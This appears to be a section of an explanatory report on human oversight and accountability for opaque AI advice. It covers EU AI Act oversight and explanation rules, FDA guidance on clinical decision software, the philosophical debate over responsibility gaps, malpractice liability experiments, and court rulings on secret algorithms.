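The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and medicine. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
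- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and none clearly entitles an overseer to the reasons for a particular output. A hospital could probably meet much of the standard with an opaque ECG network if its doctors knew the network's error rates, understood its scores and were free to ignore those scores.

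Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. People can compare two photographs for themselves, so this check makes more sense than asking two people to confirm a prediction of fraud.

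The forum post that describes Mosier and Skitka's research is only partly right that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the difficulty of supervising accurate systems. The article does mention over-reliance, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the danger, and awareness does not reliably prevent over-reliance. Regulators also need a way to find out whether oversight works in practice, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to learn whether people press it at the right time.

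Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

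American law deals more directly with whether a professional can assess the advice. A 2016 law exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) by the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version the agency issued on January 29, lists four conditions for the exemption. One is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely *primarily* on the software when they treat a patient.

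The ECG network would fail another condition, because exempt software may not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. Software that fails any condition can still be sold, but it normally has to meet the FDA's rules for devices. In effect, a manufacturer can avoid the FDA's scrutiny only if doctors can do some of the checking. The FDA's own check may be less thorough than a clinical trial, since manufacturers often have to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

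According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that manufacturers meet the review condition by stating the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. A doctor can learn a good deal from this about whether to trust the software in general, but she may not learn why it recommends a certain drug for a particular patient.

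Software previously had to offer a list of options to qualify, the law firm Hooper Lundy explains, but under the 2026 guidance the FDA will tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For instance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The rules still apply to a program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

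A doctor may be able to understand the reasons for a recommendation but have no time to examine them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats urgency as part of the review condition and believes that software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. But it has not defined "time-critical", so a manufacturer cannot be sure how much time a doctor must have to review the advice.

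## Who answers for decisions made on unexplained advice

Suppose a doctor follows an AI system's advice without being able to examine the reasons for it, and the patient dies. His family may want an explanation, somebody to blame, or money to replace his wages. People call all of these accountability, but a family can get one without the others. A full explanation may show that nobody did anything wrong, and New Zealand compensates people for injuries from medical treatment whether or not a doctor was negligent.

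Payment is the least difficult of the three to settle when advice is unexplained, because a law can specify who pays. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. From December 9, 2026, new European Union rules will treat software as a product, so people it injures can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If a system is too complex for them to prove a defect, a court can presume one once they show that a defect is likely. The rules cover injuries and damaged property, but not a wrongly refused benefit.

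### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap*, by the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), argues that learning machines cause some harm for which nobody is responsible. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. If a man burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns may do something neither its user nor its maker could have predicted.

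One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would wrongly diagnose some healthy people with cancer. A false diagnosis can cause great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for these mistakes, because he did the best he could and made the program's limits known. A pathologist could check each diagnosis and take responsibility, but then the clinic would not need the program.

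Matthias does not think a good track record settles who is responsible for a machine's errors. Even if 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly, he says, errors are still possible. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility for their errors.

A natural reply is that somebody chose to rely on the machine and can answer for that choice. A surgeon who knows that 2 percent of patients die in a certain operation cannot predict which ones will, but she can explain why she recommended the operation. Matthias himself says that society chooses to use a risky technology when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. His argument also looks stronger than it is because he does not separate moral responsibility from legal liability, or the ability to explain a decision from deserving blame for it.

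### One patient and four outcomes

A system recommends a blood thinner for a man in hospital, and his doctor cannot see why. In a trial of patients who got this recommendation, 6 in 100 had a serious clot within a month without the drug, compared with 2 in 100 with it. The drug causes serious bleeding in 1 in 100 patients.

| | Patient harmed | Patient unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the advice | 3 in 100 | 97 in 100 |
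| Doctor refuses it | 6 in 100 | 94 in 100 |

If she follows the advice and he bleeds, she can point to the trial and say that she knew nothing about him that counted against the drug. That is a good answer, and she does not deserve blame, though he may still deserve compensation.

If a clinician follows an AI system's unexplained advice and her patient stays well, nobody is likely to ask her to justify it. But if she never checked whether anyone had tested the system, she took the same unjustified risk as a colleague who also didn't check and whose patient died, and she deserves the same criticism.

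If the doctor rejects the advice to prescribe the drug and her patient has a clot, whether she is to blame depends on her reason. She may have had a good one, such as knowing about an earlier stomach bleed that nobody had entered into the system. If she just dislikes taking advice from computers, she doubled his risk of serious harm without good reason. The drug prevents four of every six clots, so it had about a two in three chance of preventing his. A court that asks whether her refusal more likely than not caused the clot could say yes. If the drug prevented only two clots in six, he would usually lose his claim, although she would have been just as careless.

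If she refuses and he stays well, she may feel that she was right, but 94 in 100 such patients stay well anyway.

In all four cases the doctor can answer for following or refusing the advice, and whether she deserves blame depends on the evidence she had, not on how the patient fared. The reply to Matthias therefore works for blame. The remaining gap is mostly in explanation, because she still cannot tell the man why the system recommended the drug for him in particular.

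The reply also depends on the doctor having had a real choice and decent evidence. If the hospital requires its staff to follow the system, the hospital has to answer for that policy. If the manufacturer hid bad test results, it has to answer for the harm that followed. A hospital that lets a system keep learning without testing it again has to answer for that choice too. Sometimes everyone is careful and something unforeseeable still goes wrong, as when a new medicine turns out to have a rare side effect. Nobody is to blame in such cases, but there is still the question of who should pay for the harm.

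### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, an operator who had little control over it takes the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

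In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the controls more than they use them. One pilot pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. The plane's angle then became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died.

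News reports concentrated more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish makes a similar point about the accident at Three Mile Island. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

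Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that people treated those mistakes as almost the whole explanation. She chose a few famous accidents, so her work does not show how common the pattern is. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer.

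She expected self-driving cars to create new crumple zones. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off while that software was driving, though the safety driver had not switched it off. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, was clearly at fault, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

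According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. That is reasonable if a doctor has the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. If the hospital gives her one minute per case and questions every override, she can fairly be held responsible for how she uses that minute, but the managers who set the limit should bear most of the remaining responsibility.

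### Answering for a source nobody fully understands

Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks opaque AI creates a deeper problem for scientists. They cannot check all of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust one another, and on her view people can trust only someone who can take responsibility. A broken instrument may disappoint a scientist, but it cannot betray her the way a colleague can by inventing data.

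People can rely on ordinary instruments they do not understand because someone else understands them. A biologist who knows nothing about optics can use a microscope if she trusts the people who built it. Koskinen argues that an opaque network has nobody who fully understands how it works and can vouch for it, so the chain of trust breaks even if tests show that the network is reliable. She therefore criticises Durán and Formanek for discussing reliability without asking who is responsible.

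She is right that nobody can vouch for every step inside the network, but the people who test it can vouch for their tests. They can also betray the people who rely on them in the ordinary way, for example by leaving out hospitals where the system did badly. Doctors who prescribed lithium before anyone knew how it worked depended on trial investigators in much the same way. Her argument about value judgements is harder to answer. Designers who decide that missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm can defend that choice, but a network may also make more mistakes about one group of patients than another without anyone having decided that it should. If testers notice this, the hospital can decide whether to accept it and answer for that decision.

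The philosopher Dina Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, thinks the debate pays too much attention to blame after the event. Someone who asks only "will this be my fault?" may accept a bad risk if she is willing to be punished. Babushkina thinks she should ask how to prevent the harm.

In Babushkina's example, a parent wants to adopt an animal that might be a dog or a wolf. The parent cannot see it and has only the verdict of a system with a high advertised success rate. The parent does not know that the system recognises wolves by the snow in the background of the photograph. Babushkina argues that the parent has a duty to work out whether the verdict is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If it is not, the parent does not know enough to decide. Using AI does not remove this duty, since the parent is still free to look for more information.

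This is good advice, and people who trust proven records could accept it, because a record is one way to judge whether a verdict is a good reason. Babushkina goes further and says a correct belief based on such a system is largely a matter of luck. That seems too strong for a system that has done well in honest tests on similar cases. She also expects a lot of the person at the end of the process. A single doctor cannot test a network on thousands of patients the way a parent can ask for a second photograph, so most of this duty has to fall on the hospital.

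### What malpractice law encourages

American malpractice law asks whether a doctor gave the care that a competent colleague would have given, known as the standard of care. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for doctors who receive AI advice. The advice can recommend standard or unusual care, it can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or reject it. That gives eight combinations. In four of them the doctor gives the right treatment and the patient has no injury to sue over. These are the other four:

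| AI advice | Doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable for the injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Standard care, right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |

The law protects doctors who stick to standard care, even when an AI correctly recommended something else. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes three lawyers' conclusion that the "safest" way to use AI is to confirm what doctors already do. If doctors feel safe following AI advice only when it matches their own judgment, a hospital gains little from a system that outperforms them.

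MedTech Dive reports that Price and colleagues think AI may eventually become part of the standard of care. According to HealthExec, they also think courts will probably accept AI advice as a defence for unusual care well before they punish doctors for rejecting such advice.

Juries decide many American malpractice cases, and jurors may not reason like lawyers. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor. Each person read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

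Doctors who accepted the system's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection, as Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports. Jurors therefore seem to consider both the AI's advice and normal practice. If so, the law discourages useful AI less than the table suggests, but a doctor who receives unusual advice has no safe option.

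In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults when they would hold a radiologist liable for a mistake. In one story, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the radiologist had used no AI, 56 percent of participants held the radiologist liable. This rose to 73 percent when an AI system had found the bleeding. When the AI had missed it too, the figure was 50 percent, but the difference from 56 percent was small enough to be chance. A hospital that buys such a system may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk whenever they disagree with it, even when they have good reason to.

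Bernstein's collaborator Michael Bruno and others presented mock jurors with another hypothetical case. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that their views of the doctor's liability depended on how AI fitted into the hospital's workflow. A 2026 trial, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used the same four kinds of story in a legal system where court-appointed experts assess the doctor.

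People in these experiments read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other. The patient was harmed in every story, so the experiments also didn't test whether people would criticise a careless doctor whose patient escaped harm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review supports having doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, with a reason other than "the system said so". In the blood thinner case, the doctor could write that she had checked the trial and found no history of bleeding. This record would help investigators judge whether she had been careful, and would protect her if she had.

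### What courts and European law require

A defendant cannot refuse a sentence the way a patient can usually refuse a doctor's advice. In *State v. Loomis*, which Green criticises, Eric Loomis argued that the secret formula behind his COMPAS score had denied him due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score. It required future scores to carry warnings, including that the formula was secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders. Judges also had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

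Loomis could therefore have spotted a false fact about himself, but he could not have told whether a true one had been given too much weight. A federal judge in Texas took a stricter view in 2017. Houston's school district could dismiss teachers over scores that a private company calculated from pupils' test results. The company's software was secret, and the district could not reproduce the scores. The judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

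European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

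This last point matters for opaque systems because a company can find out what would have changed a result by running the system again with different inputs. That explanation would accurately describe how the system behaves without describing how it works inside. The court also refused to let companies withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. They must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

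A company might try to avoid this duty by having an employee approve each result. The same court had made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. If such a decision seriously affects someone, they can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, but not most diagnostic devices, which the Act regulates separately. It would therefore probably not help a patient flagged by an ECG network.

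People will probably not be able to rely on this right before December 2, 2027. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and it is not in the chapter on high-risk systems, which the EU postponed this year. But for the uses that Article 86 covers, the rules that define high-risk systems now apply only from the December 2027 date.

### Whether justifying the system is enough

Article 86 requires an explanation of the *decision*. An institution with an opaque system might instead justify *using the system*. Suppose a benefits office publishes tests showing that 3 percent of the system's refusals are wrong, compared with 6 percent when staff decide alone. It also reports that the best readable model did worse, and offers every claimant the option of having a person decide their case afresh.

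The best argument for accepting decisions that nobody can fully explain is that people already accept them elsewhere. If a good school has 60 places and 200 suitable applicants, it may hold a lottery. Nobody can tell a disappointed child why she lost, except that her number was not drawn. But the school can explain why it holds a lottery and show that the draw was fair, which leaves her parents little to complain about. If the benefits office went back to staff who could give reasons, it would wrongly refuse twice as many people, and they would have a complaint too.

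The best argument against it is that a refusal, unlike a child's loss in a lottery, implies that the person is not entitled to what they asked for. For 3 percent of the claimants refused, this is false. The office would send them the same general justification as everyone else, so they could not tell from it that their refusal was a mistake, and if they appealed, they would not know what to argue.

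The right to appeal therefore has to do most of the work, and its value depends on how many people use it and how often it succeeds. Suppose the office refuses 50,000 claims:

| | System, no reasons | Staff, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 500 (one third) | 2,000 (two thirds) |
| Mistakes corrected on appeal | 400 (80%) | 1,800 (90%) |
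| Mistakes that remain | 1,100 | 1,200 |

The system initially makes half as many mistakes as the staff, but after appeals its advantage almost disappears. Under slightly different assumptions, the staff would do better than the system. An office that justifies its system only by its accuracy before appeals leaves out how many mistakes remain afterward. To estimate that, the office would have to investigate a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged, since those contain the mistakes that appeals miss.

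A general justification seems enough when the advice is a forecast and the person affected can decline it. For example, a patient who knows how well a screening system performs can decide whether to have the extra scan. A general justification is not enough when an authority takes away someone's income or liberty because of what it believes about them. That person also needs the kind of explanation suggested by the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which the authority can often provide even if its system is opaque.

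The general justification is still worth requiring, because it puts responsibility on the people who chose the system. The official who signs a refusal did not choose the system and may have had no time to question it. A director can answer for that choice if they have signed a public statement of why the office uses the system, how the office tested it and what alternatives it considered.
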